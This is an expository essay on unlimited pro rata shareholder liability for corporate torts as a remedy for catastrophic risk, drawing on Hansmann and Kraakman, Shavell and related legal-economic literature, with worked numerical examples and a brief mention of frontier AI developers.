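# Unlimited shareholder liability for torts as a remedy for catastrophic risk, and how it compares with jailing executives

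## Limited liability and harms larger than a company's assets

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its debts. Someone who buys $10,000 of shares can lose the $10,000, but the company's creditors have no claim on her house or savings. All American jurisdictions now recognise some form of the rule (Verstein 2024, *Incorporating Responsibility*), and virtually all other countries appear to have it too (Carney 1998, *Limited Liability*, an encyclopedia survey of the literature). According to Carney, its main advantage is that it draws money into risky businesses from people who do not run them and are badly placed to monitor those who do.

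When a company does more damage than it can pay for, its shareholders lose at most the value of their shares, and the victims bear the unpaid damage. This leads to underdeterrence, meaning that the people making decisions have too little incentive to avoid harm because they do not bear its full cost. Verstein gives the example of a single shareholder who founds a company with $1 million. The company earns $300,000 a year for twenty years and pays all of it out to her, $6 million in total. Then a toxic harm comes to light that entitles its victim to $500,000. If the company no longer has that much, the victim bears the shortfall, and the shareholder keeps her $6 million.

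### How a judgment gets paid

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently causing injury, for which the victim can sue for money damages. Crimes differ in that the state prosecutes them and seeks punishment. An employer is liable for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, which is how most accidents in a business become debts of the company.

Tort law has two main standards for deciding whether an injurer owes damages. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. If a chemical tank bursts despite every sensible precaution, the neighbours recover nothing under negligence and their full losses under strict liability. Limited liability comes into play when a company owes damages under either standard and cannot pay them.

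*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, a 1991 paper by the American law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, gives the example of a hypothetical company with $50 million of liability insurance and $10 million in assets that a court could seize. If the company causes $150 million in damage, the insurer pays the first $50 million and the company's assets cover the next $10 million. The remaining $90 million, the part of the tort judgment that neither can cover, is called excess liability. A company in this position is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few seizable assets to pay the damages a court awards.

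Even the company's $10 million in assets may not all go to the victims. In an American bankruptcy, a lender with security over the company's property collects ahead of them, and the victims share what remains with the ordinary creditors in proportion to their claims. If a bank had a mortgage on $6 million of the assets, the victims and everyone else would divide $4 million. Secured borrowing therefore reduces the amount available to victims.

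The company could have bought more insurance, but many companies do not buy much. Hansmann and Kraakman asked Aetna, a large American insurer, about the roughly 350,000 policies it wrote for businesses outside the Fortune 500. About a third had a limit of around $300,000 per accident, a third around $500,000 and a third around $1 million, and only one firm in ten carried extra cover. These 1990 figures came from one insurer by telephone, so they are no guide to what firms carry today. Aetna also estimated that only about 100 claims a year used up a whole policy, which makes the low limits look harmless.

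That number is probably too low, though, because victims settle. In the $150 million accident, suppose they put their chance of winning in court at two thirds. They could collect only $60 million if they won, so a trial is worth $40 million to them on average. If the insurer offers $45 million, they should take it. The policy is never exhausted, the company carries on, and no court records an unpaid judgment. If the shareholders owed the rest and had the money, the same trial would be worth $100 million, and the victims would hold out for at least that. Counts of companies bankrupted by tort judgments therefore understate how often the harm exceeded the company's assets, though this example doesn't show by how much.

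### Lenders and accident victims

If a company runs out of money, limited liability stops a bank that lent to it from pursuing the shareholders, just as it stops an accident victim. But the bank chose to lend, and it could look at the company's accounts first. If it thinks there is a one in twenty chance that the company will fail within the year and leave nothing, it can break even by charging roughly five percentage points more than it would charge a safe borrower. It can also take security, forbid the company to pay out its assets to shareholders, or refuse to lend until the owner gives a personal guarantee. Carney reports general agreement that the cost of credit rises to reflect the risk, so the company's owners end up paying for the protection that limited liability gives them against lenders.

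Hansmann and Kraakman distinguish tort victims from contract creditors solely by whether they can bargain over the risk that a company will be unable to pay. A pedestrian hit by a company's van had no chance to check its balance sheet or ask for a premium to cover that risk, and the owners alone decided how much property he could claim. Hansmann and Kraakman keep limited liability for contract debts because there it is a default term that the parties can price and change. Shareholders often waive it, for instance when a parent company guarantees a subsidiary's loan. They add that a bank may be better able to absorb a loss than the owner of a small firm, so a rule that always put the owner's whole wealth behind the firm's loans would often leave the risk with the party less able to bear it.

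Some victims fall between the two groups. A customer hurt by a product and a worker hurt on the job both had a contract with the company, yet courts often treat their injuries as torts. Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether people in the victim's position could have assessed the risk beforehand and refused to deal with the company. If they could, the claim counts as contractual and the shareholders keep their protection. Courts already draw a similar line when they decide whether a customer's waiver of a warranty is valid, and Hansmann and Kraakman would leave the matter there. This passes over the problem rather quickly, because many serious injuries come from products and workplaces, and people can litigate for years over questions such as how much a worker knew about a chemical.

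One defence of limited liability, from Carney, is that lenders' vigilance may benefit accident victims, since a bank that keeps its borrower out of dangerous work protects the neighbours too. That protection is likely to be weakest where the bank holds good security, because it then gets its money back even if the neighbours are harmed. Another defence, from Verstein, is that potential victims can buy life and health insurance, so an unpaid judgment need not ruin them. Insurance does soften the hardship for many people, but it does not make the company more careful, because it only moves the loss from the victim to the victim's insurer.

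### Veil piercing

In exceptional cases, courts ignore limited liability and hold a shareholder responsible for the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. In Verstein's summary of the usual test, the claimant must show that the company had no real existence apart from its owner, and that respecting the separation would lead to injustice. The claimant usually can't prove the first part if the owner keeps proper accounts, documents the company's decisions and is clear about when he is acting for it, so a sophisticated defendant rarely loses.

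American law students study this problem through *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. A negligently driven taxi severely injured John Walkovszky. The taxi belonged to a fleet of twenty cabs that its owners had divided among ten companies, and they withdrew each company's income as it came in. Cabs in such cases carry the minimum insurance that state law requires, usually a small fraction of the cost of a serious accident. The court refused to make the main shareholder pay, reasoning that people may lawfully incorporate a business specifically to escape personal liability.

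*Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson 1991) is the standard count of American veil-piercing decisions. It found 1,583 cases through 1985 in which a court had ruled on whether to pierce the veil. Courts did so in 636 of them, about 40%, and every one of those involved a company with few owners or a company inside a corporate group. Only nine of the 1,583 cases concerned public corporations, whose shares trade among many investors, and courts pierced the veil in none of the nine.

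The 40% is the success rate among disputes that people thought worth fighting to a published opinion, not the odds facing an ordinary shareholder. Thompson warns that these disputes may not be representative, since most cases settle and many rulings go unreported. The nine cases are a small sample too, but they are few because plaintiffs' lawyers have hardly thought such claims worth trying. Christina Boyd and David Hoffman, who studied veil-piercing litigation for the *Northwestern University Law Review*, came to a similar view, writing that a defendant can do "very little, apart from being very big," to protect itself.

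Researchers disagree about whether tort victims do better or worse than other claimants. Thompson found that courts pierced less often in tort cases than in contract cases, the opposite of what the argument about lenders and pedestrians would support. Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, found that tort claims succeeded more often. It seems fairly clear that courts mostly react to misconduct by owners. Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 recent decisions that upheld a piercing claim, and judged that in about three quarters of them the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or siphoned off the company's assets. An honestly run, properly documented company that causes a disaster far beyond its means has done neither. The doctrine is not about to change in the United States. In February 2025 the Supreme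 Court passed up an opportunity to reshape it in a trademark case, *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers*, and unanimously refused to make a defendant's affiliates answer for the defendant's damages when they were not parties to the suit (Bracewell, 2025).

### The 1991 proposal

Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that when a tort judgment exceeds a company's assets and insurance, the shareholders should pay the excess. Each would owe it pro rata, in proportion to his or her share of the company's equity, so a holder of 1% of the company in the $150 million accident would owe $900,000 of the missing $90 million. Shareholders would still have limited liability for contract debts.

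Earlier critics had mostly proposed narrower rules, such as liability for parent companies alone or for small firms alone. Hansmann and Kraakman thought any such limit would encourage companies to restructure just enough to escape the rule. If only wholly owned subsidiaries lost their protection, a parent could regain it by selling 5% of its most dangerous subsidiary to outsiders. They concluded that the rule had to cover listed companies too, although they did not expect those companies' shareholders to pay often. In practice, it would mostly affect parent companies and the owners of closely held firms, which have only a handful of shareholders.

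They claimed to have shown only that the standard defences of the existing rule are weak and that its defenders now carry the burden of proof. They did not claim to have proved that the new rule would work better, and they said that the statistical and case studies one would want for such a decision did not exist. Their argument therefore falls well short of a case for legislation. A reader can accept every criticism of limited liability and still ask for evidence that its replacement would not do more harm, particularly if shareholders found ways to dodge it.

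Like shareholder liability, imprisoning the executives who took the risk remains possible when the company has no assets left. It also punishes the people who made the decision, whereas most shareholders of a large company had no part in it. But it does not compensate victims. Hansmann and Kraakman discuss it only in a footnote. They accept that criminal liability for managers may be necessary for serious offences that are hard to detect, but consider punishing individuals far too costly to replace a company's tort liability in general. One of their reasons is that managers who must pay the company's uninsured damages themselves will spend too much on safety or, more probably, resign.

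The choice between these remedies depends largely on facts that are hard to establish. Carney remarks that a legal system tends to have one liability rule for everybody, so few places have had limited and unlimited liability side by side. The existing evidence is of several kinds. Economists model how owners and managers would behave under each rule if they were rational. Legal scholars examine whether a court could identify thousands of shareholders and collect from them. Some jurisdictions once held shareholders personally liable, and their history bears on whether companies can raise money under such a rule. Modern data show how often companies cause harm they cannot pay for, and whether they arrange their affairs to avoid paying. For unprecedented accidents, such as a catastrophe caused by a company that trains the most capable AI models, there are only worked scenarios, whose results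 depend on the figures assumed.

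## What economic models say about making shareholders pay

The standard model of a company too poor to pay for its accidents comes from Shavell (1986), *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A strictly liable owner spends x on precautions, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident would do harm H, and a court could reach assets worth A. The best outcome for society minimises x + p(x)·H, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral owner, who cares only about average gains and losses, instead minimises x + p(x)·min(H, A), because nobody can take more than A from her. If A is at least as large as H, the two sums are the same and she takes the right amount of care. If A is smaller, she treats a harm of H as though it were only A.

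Suppose a company has $1 billion of reachable assets and runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. A $20 million safety measure would cut the risk to 0.5%. The measure would prevent $50 million of expected harm (0.5% of $10 billion), so society should want the company to buy it. But it would save the owner only $5 million (0.5% of $1 billion), so she skips it.

In this model, shareholder liability works by raising A. If a court could also reach the shareholders' other property, the measure would save them 0.5% of their total reachable wealth. That saving exceeds $20 million once their reachable wealth passes $4 billion, so the measure can be worth buying even if they have less than the full $10 billion. A $45 million measure with the same effect would still be worth buying for society, but the shareholders would want it only if they had more than $9 billion to lose.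 As their reachable wealth rises, shareholders therefore buy the cheapest precautions first. Shavell proved a general version: an owner takes no care below some level of assets, and above that level her care rises with her assets.

Negligence strengthens the incentive, because a company that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts regard the $20 million measure as reasonable care, buying it removes the whole 1% risk of losing the company's assets, not just half of it, and an owner with a little over $2 billion at stake will buy. This depends on courts knowing which precautions were reasonable, which is doubtful for an unprecedented kind of accident. It also depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later article, strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Accident victims can't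 seize money already spent on safety, so they in effect pay for part of the precautions. Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, cite a model in which firms even take too much care for this reason. The subsidy is tiny for rare disasters, though, at about $100,000 on a $20 million measure that leaves a 0.5% chance of bankruptcy.

### Harm beyond anyone's wealth

If the harm were $10 trillion and all the shareholders together had $200 billion, society should be willing to pay up to $50 billion to cut the risk from 1% to 0.5%. With unlimited liability, the shareholders would pay up to $1 billion. That is 200 times as much as the owner of the $1 billion company would have paid with limited liability, but only a fiftieth of what the reduction is worth. The shareholders would also gain nothing by reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $200 billion, because either disaster would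 take everything they own.

A disaster could also be so severe that no court survives to hear the claims. Shareholders would not expect to pay damages for such an event, however rich they are. Liability would still give them a reason to buy precautions that also prevent smaller accidents, but no reason to buy one that guards only against the worst case.

Courts could try to make up for this by awarding extra damages for accidents the company can afford to pay for. Che and Spier doubt that this helps, because extra damages add to the punishment only when the harm is small, which is the outcome society would prefer, and they give the company another reason to move its assets out of reach. Shavell also mentions imprisonment, but that needs a working court too.

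### Entry, size and debt

The owner also decides whether to enter a dangerous business at all. Suppose a project would earn $50 million and carry a 1% risk of $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society is better off without the project. But an owner with $1 billion at stake expects to pay only $10 million in damages, so she goes ahead. She would drop the project only if she had more than $5 billion to lose. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant because it could lose only its $100 million of assets in an accident costing billions. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that limited liability draws too much investment into hazardous industries.

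Shareholder liability would solve this problem only under strict liability. Under negligence, a business that is dangerous even when run carefully can still look profitable, no matter how wealthy its shareholders are.

Limited liability has an ambiguous effect on the size of each firm. It encourages a taxi company to add cabs by letting it pass part of the extra accident costs on to victims. But each new cab is also an asset that people hit by the company's other cabs can seize, which discourages growth. Hansmann and Kraakman expect firms to be too small where accidents are fairly common and don't cost much more than the firm is worth. They think firms may be too large where there is a small chance of a catastrophe far beyond the firm's value, as at the chemical plant in Bhopal, and that chance rises faster than output as the firm grows. They also note that the reason to stay small disappears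 if a company can put its assets into separate subsidiaries at no cost. The owners of the cab that hit John Walkovszky had divided their assets in much the same way.

Debt makes the problem worse. If the company with $1 billion of assets borrows $600 million and pays it out to its shareholders, only $400 million is left to lose. The $20 million safety measure would then save the owner $2 million instead of $5 million. Under shareholder liability the payout would not protect her, because claimants could still reach the $600 million. Closing the company early has a similar effect when harm takes decades to appear, because American states commonly let claimants pursue former shareholders for only three to five years after a company dissolves.

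### Investors who do not run the company

The most serious theoretical objection is that liability for passive investors can make the person in charge less careful. Che and Spier illustrate this with an entrepreneur who has no money and borrows $300 to buy a taxi medallion, the licence that a New York cab needs. The medallion keeps its value, and the cab earns another $200. There is a 20% chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm, and the entrepreneur can cut it to 10% by taking care that costs him $18 worth of effort.

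If the medallion secures the loan, the lender gets his $300 back whatever happens and charges no interest. The entrepreneur has $200 to lose, so care saves him 10% of that, or $20. Care costs $18, so he is careful. If victims could seize the medallion first, the lender would demand about $333 to cover the risk. The entrepreneur would then have only $167 to lose, and care would save him $16.70, which is less than it costs. If the lender also had to pay whatever the victims could not collect, he would demand $389, and care would save the entrepreneur only $11. When the lender bears more risk, the entrepreneur owes more and has less to lose in an accident.

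Che and Spier apply the same reasoning to outside shareholders. Investors who might owe damages would want more shares for their money, leaving the entrepreneur with fewer. They conclude that this somewhat supports limited liability, unless the shareholders have enough control over the company to make it safer.

But this conclusion relies on the entrepreneur having nothing else to lose. Suppose that in the same example investors put up the $300 for shares, and that the pro rata rule applies. An accident leaves $500 of the $1,000 unpaid, and the investors would want 75% of the company to make up for their share of that risk. The entrepreneur keeps 25%, worth $125 if nothing goes wrong. If he also has at least $125 of his own, an accident costs him $250, made up of his shares and a quarter of the unpaid $500. Taking care then saves him $25 on average for $18 of effort, so he does it. If he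 has no other property, he has only $125 to lose, against $167 if the investors had kept limited liability. In this example, pro rata liability therefore strengthens the incentive to take care if the person in charge has money of his own, and weakens it if he doesn't. Che and Spier favour letting victims reach an entrepreneur's personal assets.

In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) argues for controller liability, which would make those who control a company liable for its torts, rather than all its shareholders. This would avoid charging passive investors for risks they can't influence, but leave less wealth available to pay damages.

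Lenders would not have to charge more under Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 proposal, because the company would pay them before its accident victims. The proposal puts lenders first because the victims could still collect from the shareholders. Che and Spier, who do not rely on shareholder liability, would give lenders priority only up to the amount the business needs, which in the example is $300 for the medallion. This would stop the owner from borrowing more just to leave victims with nothing.

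### Do managers care what shareholders lose?

In a large listed company, managers usually own few of the shares, and most shareholders have no say in how it is run. Hansmann and Kraakman think managers would still respond to shareholder liability, because their pay and jobs depend partly on the share price. If investors might owe billions after an accident, the share price should fall when the company's activities become more dangerous. Investors and analysts would also have more reason to study those dangers.

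They add that if shareholders' lack of control over managers were a reason to limit their liability, it would also be a reason not to hold the company liable at all, which few people would accept. Suppose a company with $2 billion of net assets does $3 billion of damage. If shareholders should not pay the last $1 billion because they can't influence managers, they should not lose the first $2 billion either.

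This reply answers the claim that shareholders' losses never affect managers, but it is weaker against the claim that managers mainly want their company to survive and grow. Such managers care about the first $2 billion because it bankrupts the company, but they have less reason to care about the last $1 billion, which falls on other people after the company has failed. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that this position is not completely indefensible, though they think most evidence and scholarly opinion are against it.

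Even if managers ignored the shareholders' losses completely, the rule could still reduce overinvestment, though it would not make any existing plant safer. Investors would pay less for shares in dangerous companies, so fewer such companies would raise the money to start. Investors who had to cover the harm would refuse to fund the project with $100 million of expected harm and $50 million of earnings.

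The opposite worry is that managers would become too careful. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a manager has only one job and may lose it if the company goes bankrupt. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that excess liability falls on shareholders after the company has failed, so it does little to make failure more likely.

The exception is settlements. If victims could also collect from shareholders, they would have less reason to accept a low offer that keeps the company running, as the victims of the $150 million accident did, so companies would go bankrupt more often. Managers might then have too much reason to avoid accidents that would soon bankrupt the company. They would still have very little reason to avoid harm that comes to light twenty years after they retire. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that such harm affects managers' decisions now, except through the share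 price.

The prospect of losing future profits may also make a company with limited liability more careful than Shavell's model predicts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insuring frontier AI developers, describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its current assets. If the company with $1 billion of assets also expected future profits worth $3.5 billion today, its owner would have $4.5 billion to lose and would buy the $20 million safety measure without any new rule. When accidents are the main threat to a company's survival, the company may take more care than is efficient.

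The effect reverses when the firm is likely to fail for ordinary business reasons. If the owner thinks there is an even chance that competitors will put her out of business before an accident could happen, the future profits she would lose in an accident are worth much less to her. Evans and Gilpatric find that such firms take less care than Shavell's model predicts. Shareholder liability would matter most for these firms, because commercial failure would not take the shareholders' other property, and they would still have it to lose in an accident.

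### Owners who fear ruin

The analysis so far assumes an owner who cares only about average outcomes. Most people will pay to avoid even a small chance of losing their house, so an owner who is personally liable may spend more on safety than the harm justifies, or give up a business worth running. Hansmann and Kraakman accept that when an individual owns a small company, the best outcome may be to leave part of the loss with the victim. They also point out that Shavell's benchmark is the level of care that would suit someone indifferent to risk, so an uninsured individual who takes less care than that is not necessarily behaving inefficiently.

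They still think limited liability is a poor way to protect such owners, because it gives the most protection to those who put the least money into the company. They would prefer courts to reduce the damages small firms owe, and they expect judges and juries to do this anyway from a sense of fairness. But juries that go by fairness could easily reduce damages too much, or for the wrong firms. The argument about fear of ruin also has little force when the shareholder is a large parent company with many other businesses.

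Insurance would help cautious owners more. Under limited liability they have little reason to buy enough. In the $10 billion example, full cover at a fair price would cost $100 million, and $90 million of that would pay for losses the owner would never have borne herself. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral owner with less than H to lose buys no liability insurance, and that a risk-averse owner buys it only if her assets are above a certain level. If shareholders owed what the company could not pay, owners with enough personal wealth would want full cover, and the insurer would charge dangerous companies more. Hansmann and Kraakman expect the rule to work mostly this way for small firms. Some firms would close because they could not find insurance they could afford. Hansmann and Kraakman see this as an advantage, since a firm that survives only by leaving its victims unpaid may not be worth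 having.

### Requiring insurance instead

Instead of making shareholders liable, a legislature could require dangerous companies to insure. In Shavell's model, a fully insured company takes the efficient amount of care if the insurer can observe its precautions and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, the company takes no care, because the insurer covers all the harm and the premium stays the same however careful the company is. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $200 million of assets that must buy a $1 billion policy. The insurer can check whether the utility has installed a safety device, but may not know how well it trains its operators. Without insurance, the utility might train them better because its own $200 million would be at risk.

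Compulsory insurance would still reduce overinvestment, because the premium has to cover the expected harm. Shavell also considers a cruder rule, requiring a minimum level of assets. Suppose a chemical plant could do several million dollars of damage but its expected harm is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million of assets would keep out owners who could easily pay for the expected harm. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that either rule can improve decisions about whether to take part in a dangerous activity, but may wrongly exclude people with few assets.

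Hansmann and Kraakman argue that a regulator requiring insurance could not set the right level of cover for every firm and technology, and that the levels would become outdated. Insurers also limit how much they will sell. In 1990 an Aetna executive told them that, outside specialty markets, no company could buy more than $400 to $500 million of liability cover. The limits may be higher now, but a $10 billion accident would have far exceeded them then. Millions of investors can share a loss that no insurer will take on. In industries where people with few assets could easily take over the dangerous work, Hansmann and Kraakman would combine shareholder liability with compulsory insurance.

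A harder problem is that insurers need to estimate the risk. Simkovic (2018), in *Limited Liability and the Known Unknown*, argues that companies usually learn about a new danger before regulators do. He proposes charging companies an annual fee to keep limited liability. If the fee is $1 million, a company that expects its shareholders to owe $100,000 a year on average would give up limited liability, and one that expects them to owe $10 million would pay. Regulators could then look closely at industries where most companies pay, and raise the fee there. This would only reveal dangers that companies know about. It also depends on shareholders believing that they would really have to pay if their company gave up limited liability, since otherwise nearly every company would give it up.

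### Benefits that the company does not capture

Shavell's model leaves out benefits to people outside the company, such as customers who would have paid more or towns that get new jobs. Hou (2021), in *Limited liability and investment*, adds them. Suppose the project with $50 million of earnings and $100 million of expected harm also brings outsiders $80 million in benefits. Society then gains $30 million on net. Under full liability the owner expects to lose $50 million and abandons the project, while under limited liability she goes ahead. In less extreme cases, full liability makes her more careful but also raises her costs, so she produces too little. As the outside benefits shrink, full liability gets close to the best possible outcome.

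Hou (2023), in *Limited shareholder liability on corporate tort rethink*, concludes that limited liability may help when a company has advanced technology and little competition, because such a company tends to produce too little and limited liability encourages it to expand. Full liability may be necessary for companies in highly competitive markets, whose products others can easily copy. Hou does not consider disagreements between shareholders or the possibility that bondholders might share the liability.

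The trouble with this defence is that the value of limited liability to an owner depends on how much harm she could leave unpaid, not on her project's outside benefits. An equally dangerous project with no outside benefits gets the same help. A government that wanted to encourage useful projects could pay for their benefits directly and still hold the owner liable for the harm. Limited liability would be the better tool only if the government had no practical way to do this, which may be true for some new technologies.

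Liability also affects how much a firm tests a product before launching it. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) models a firm that can keep testing before it decides whether to launch or abandon a product. If damages are zero, the firm launches at once. If damages equal the most the firm can pay, it tests more, but still less than a regulator would want, even when society gains more from the launch than the firm does. Shareholder liability would raise that maximum, so it should lead to more testing. A regulator might do better still by setting lower damages for firms that tested thoroughly.

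### What the models assume

All these calculations assume the risk is known. Suppose the company's managers believe the $20 million measure would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, when it would really cut it from 1% to 0.5%. The shareholders would then need more than $40 billion at stake, instead of $4 billion, for the measure to look worthwhile. Underestimating the risk tenfold therefore weakens the incentive as much as losing nine tenths of their wealth would. Liability gives owners a reason to correct such a mistake, but there may be little evidence about an accident with no precedent, and optimistic people are more likely to start companies that carry such risks.

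The models also assume that victims can identify who harmed them. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates injurers who can't pay from injurers who are never caught, two problems that earlier writers had treated as one. Reaching shareholders' wealth helps only with injurers who can't pay. For example, it doesn't help a cancer victim if nobody can show which factory's chemicals caused the cancer.

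The models predict the direction of each effect much better than its size. By Shavell's reasoning, a company with $1 billion to lose will very likely take too little care over a $10 billion risk. But his reasoning doesn't show how much safer the company would become if its shareholders were liable, because that depends on how managers respond to the share price, how much insurers can observe and how much money courts could collect. In Hansmann and Kraakman's analysis, firms could be too small or too large, so only data on real companies can show which happens.

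## The pro rata rule and the legal objections to collecting it

Shareholder liability makes a company more careful only if its shareholders expect to pay. The company in the earlier example has $1 billion of assets and might do $10 billion of harm. Its $20 million safety measure was worth buying once its owners had more than $4 billion to lose. Under unlimited liability, the shareholders would lose the company's $1 billion and owe the other $9 billion, so the measure would be worth buying if a court could collect a little over a third of what they owed. The rule can therefore improve safety even if many shareholders never pay, although the victims would not be fully compensated. How much a court could collect depends on the details of the rule, and on whether a court in one state can order a shareholder in another to pay.

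### How much each shareholder owes

The main alternative to the pro rata rule is joint and several liability, which lets victims demand the whole excess liability from any one shareholder. Hansmann and Kraakman compare the two rules using the example of a hotel company. A wealthy investor owns 5%, and two hoteliers with little other money own 95%. A fire does $200 million more damage than the company can pay for. The investor owes $10 million under the pro rata rule and $200 million under joint and several liability. The example draws on a fire at the Dupont Plaza Hotel in San Juan, which led to a lawsuit with 2,337 plaintiffs.

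If all the shareholders can pay, the pro rata rule and joint and several liability produce the same result, because a shareholder who pays more than his share can generally recover the difference from the others. The rules then differ only in who has to collect the money. Under the pro rata rule the victims do, and under joint and several liability the richest shareholder does most of the work. When some shareholders are too poor to pay, the results differ too. The hoteliers owe $190 million under the pro rata rule, and the victims will never collect most of it.

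Joint and several liability is therefore the stronger deterrent in a small company. Partners owe their firm's debts this way, and so do shareholders when a court pierces the corporate veil. A rich shareholder who might have to pay everyone's share will check that the company has enough insurance and that the other owners have money. Under the pro rata rule, investors can instead strike a bargain at the victims' expense. Suppose a rich investor and a poor one start a dangerous business, and the rich one puts up 40% of the capital in return for 50% of the shares. The extra 10% pays her for accepting half of any excess liability. The poor partner can't pay his half, so that loss would fall on the victims, and both partners can profit from a business that does more harm than good.

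Joint and several liability would not work for shares that trade on a stock market. Anyone who bought a single share would risk everything they own, so a share would be far more dangerous for a billionaire than for a student with no savings. Rich people would sell, leaving the shares with those least able to pay. Each shareholder would also need to know how rich the others were, which would change with every trade. Under the pro rata rule, a shareholder's portion of the bill depends only on how many shares she owns. A share then carries the same expected cost for everyone except the few whom the bill would bankrupt, and investors can reduce the risk in the usual way, by owning small amounts of many companies.

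Hansmann and Kraakman say they would find it hard to choose between the rules if every company had only a handful of owners. They prefer the pro rata rule for all companies because it is clearly better for listed ones and a single rule is simpler. But they also expect the rule to matter mostly outside the stock market, for parent companies and closely held firms, where its advantage is less clear. The choice makes no difference to a parent that owns all of its subsidiary, but it could matter a lot to the victims of a firm like the hotel, whose owners could arrange for the poorest of them to hold most of the shares.

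### The liability date

Shares change hands constantly, and years can pass between an accident and a final judgment. A court therefore needs a liability date to determine which shareholders owe the excess liability, even if they later sell their shares.

Liability is hardest to evade if it falls on whoever owned shares on the date of the harm, because nobody can sell before an accident they don't expect. But some harms have no single date. Asbestos injured people gradually over ten or twenty years, so a court would have to divide the bill among everyone who had owned shares during that time. Former shareholders could never be sure they had escaped liability, because even someone who had owned a share for a week could receive a bill decades later for a danger no one knew about at the time.

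If liability fell on whoever held shares at the date of judgment, a court would need only the current list of shareholders. But shareholders would have years of warning, and once claims looked likely to exceed the company's value, each would want to sell their shares, or even give them away, to people from whom nobody could collect. By the time of the judgment, there might be few shareholders worth pursuing.

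The date victims file their claims falls between these two, and it gives most shareholders clear notice that they may owe something. But after a sudden disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak, shareholders could sell in the days before the first lawsuit. In a slow disaster, the first few lawsuits would prompt other shareholders to sell before the rest were filed. Claims filed in different months would also fall on different groups of shareholders, which would make it harder to try the claims together.

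Hansmann and Kraakman propose a compromise they call an information-based rule. Liability falls on whoever holds shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims file the claims, when the company's managers first learn that such claims are highly probable, or when the company dissolves without a successor that has agreed to take on its liabilities. Suppose a chemical plant leaks on 1 March, its managers learn on 2 March that thousands of people will almost certainly sue, and the first lawsuit arrives on 10 March. The liability date is 2 March, so someone who sells on 5 March still owes part of the damages. The dissolution provision covers owners who close a company before a hidden hazard comes to light.

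Management could fix the date itself by announcing that it expects claims larger than the company's net value. It would have good reason to, because until a date was set, buyers would fear taking on the debt along with the shares, and trading would probably collapse. Waiting would not help existing shareholders, since a court would probably choose the day management became aware anyway. If management said nothing or chose too late a date, the victims could ask a court to set one, and the court would resolve any doubt in favour of the earliest plausible date. Anyone who bought shares after the date would owe nothing for that accident. Former shareholders could insure against the eventual bill. Insurers already sell cover for losses that have happened but whose size is uncertain, most famously after a fire at an MGM hotel.

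The rule works less well for slow harms because it depends on what managers know. If a company suspects that its product causes cancer but never pays for a study, its managers may not become aware for many years that claims are highly probable, and shareholders can sell in the meantime without owing anything. If investors share the suspicion, sellers would bear part of the cost through a lower share price, so the problem is greater when only the company's scientists know. Securities law may oblige managers to disclose what they know, but it gives them little reason to find out more.

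A liability date also creates a conflict between old and new shareholders. The new shareholders own the company, while the old ones owe whatever it can't pay. Suppose the company is worth $3 billion, the claims total $10 billion, and the victims have an even chance of winning, so they would settle for $5 billion. A settlement would cost the old shareholders $2 billion, against an average of $3.5 billion if the case goes to trial. But it would leave the new shareholders with nothing, while a trial would leave them with an average of $1.5 billion. If the new shareholders control the company, they will reject the settlement at the old shareholders' expense. Hansmann and Kraakman recognise this conflict and would give management a duty to prevent it, for example by insuring the company against the claims soon after the liability date. Where that was impossible, they suggest that a separate committee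 might have to negotiate the settlement.

### The order in which creditors collect

Accident victims now rank alongside a company's ordinary creditors, behind secured lenders. Hansmann and Kraakman would rank victims behind everyone who has a contract with the company, and let victims collect from the shareholders whatever the company can't pay.

In the $150 million accident, the insurer paid $50 million and the company had $10 million in assets. Suppose a bank has a mortgage on $6 million of those assets and the company owes its suppliers $4 million. At present the bank takes its $6 million, and the victims receive about $3.8 million of the remaining $4 million. Under the proposal, the bank and the suppliers would collect in full and the victims would get nothing from the company. The shareholders would owe the victims $100 million, so a holder of 1% of the shares would owe $1 million.

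This order would be a default, and a lender could agree to be paid after accident victims in return for a higher interest rate. Hansmann and Kraakman considered making the opposite order the default and rejected it for two reasons. First, suppliers and small lenders can fairly easily find out how much a company already owes, but they would struggle to judge how likely it is to poison someone. Second, the opposite order would be harder to contract around, because lenders who wanted protection would need the shareholders to guarantee the company's debts, and the managers of a listed company have no obvious way to make that promise for thousands of people. The new order would apply only to later loans, to avoid giving existing lenders a windfall.

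Hansmann and Kraakman say that victims would be better off too, because they could pursue the shareholders. That is true only if the victims collect enough. In the example, they benefit if a court collects about 4% of what the shareholders owe, but the threshold can be much higher for a large company. Suppose a listed company with no insurance, $2 billion of assets and $1 billion of unsecured bonds does $3 billion of damage. Today the victims would share the assets with the bondholders and receive $1.5 billion. Under the proposal they would get $1 billion from the company, and if they collected less than a quarter of the $2 billion owed by shareholders, they would be worse off than under limited liability. A legislature that doubted whether courts could collect from shareholders could keep the present ranking of claims, although lenders would then charge dangerous companies more than they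 would under the proposal.

### Holding companies and funds

A shareholder is often another company, so the rule must cover corporate shareholders that can't pay their part of the damages. Otherwise, an investor could avoid liability by holding shares in a dangerous business through a shell company with no other assets. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proposal, if a corporate shareholder's assets don't cover what it owes, its own owners owe the remainder in proportion to their holdings.

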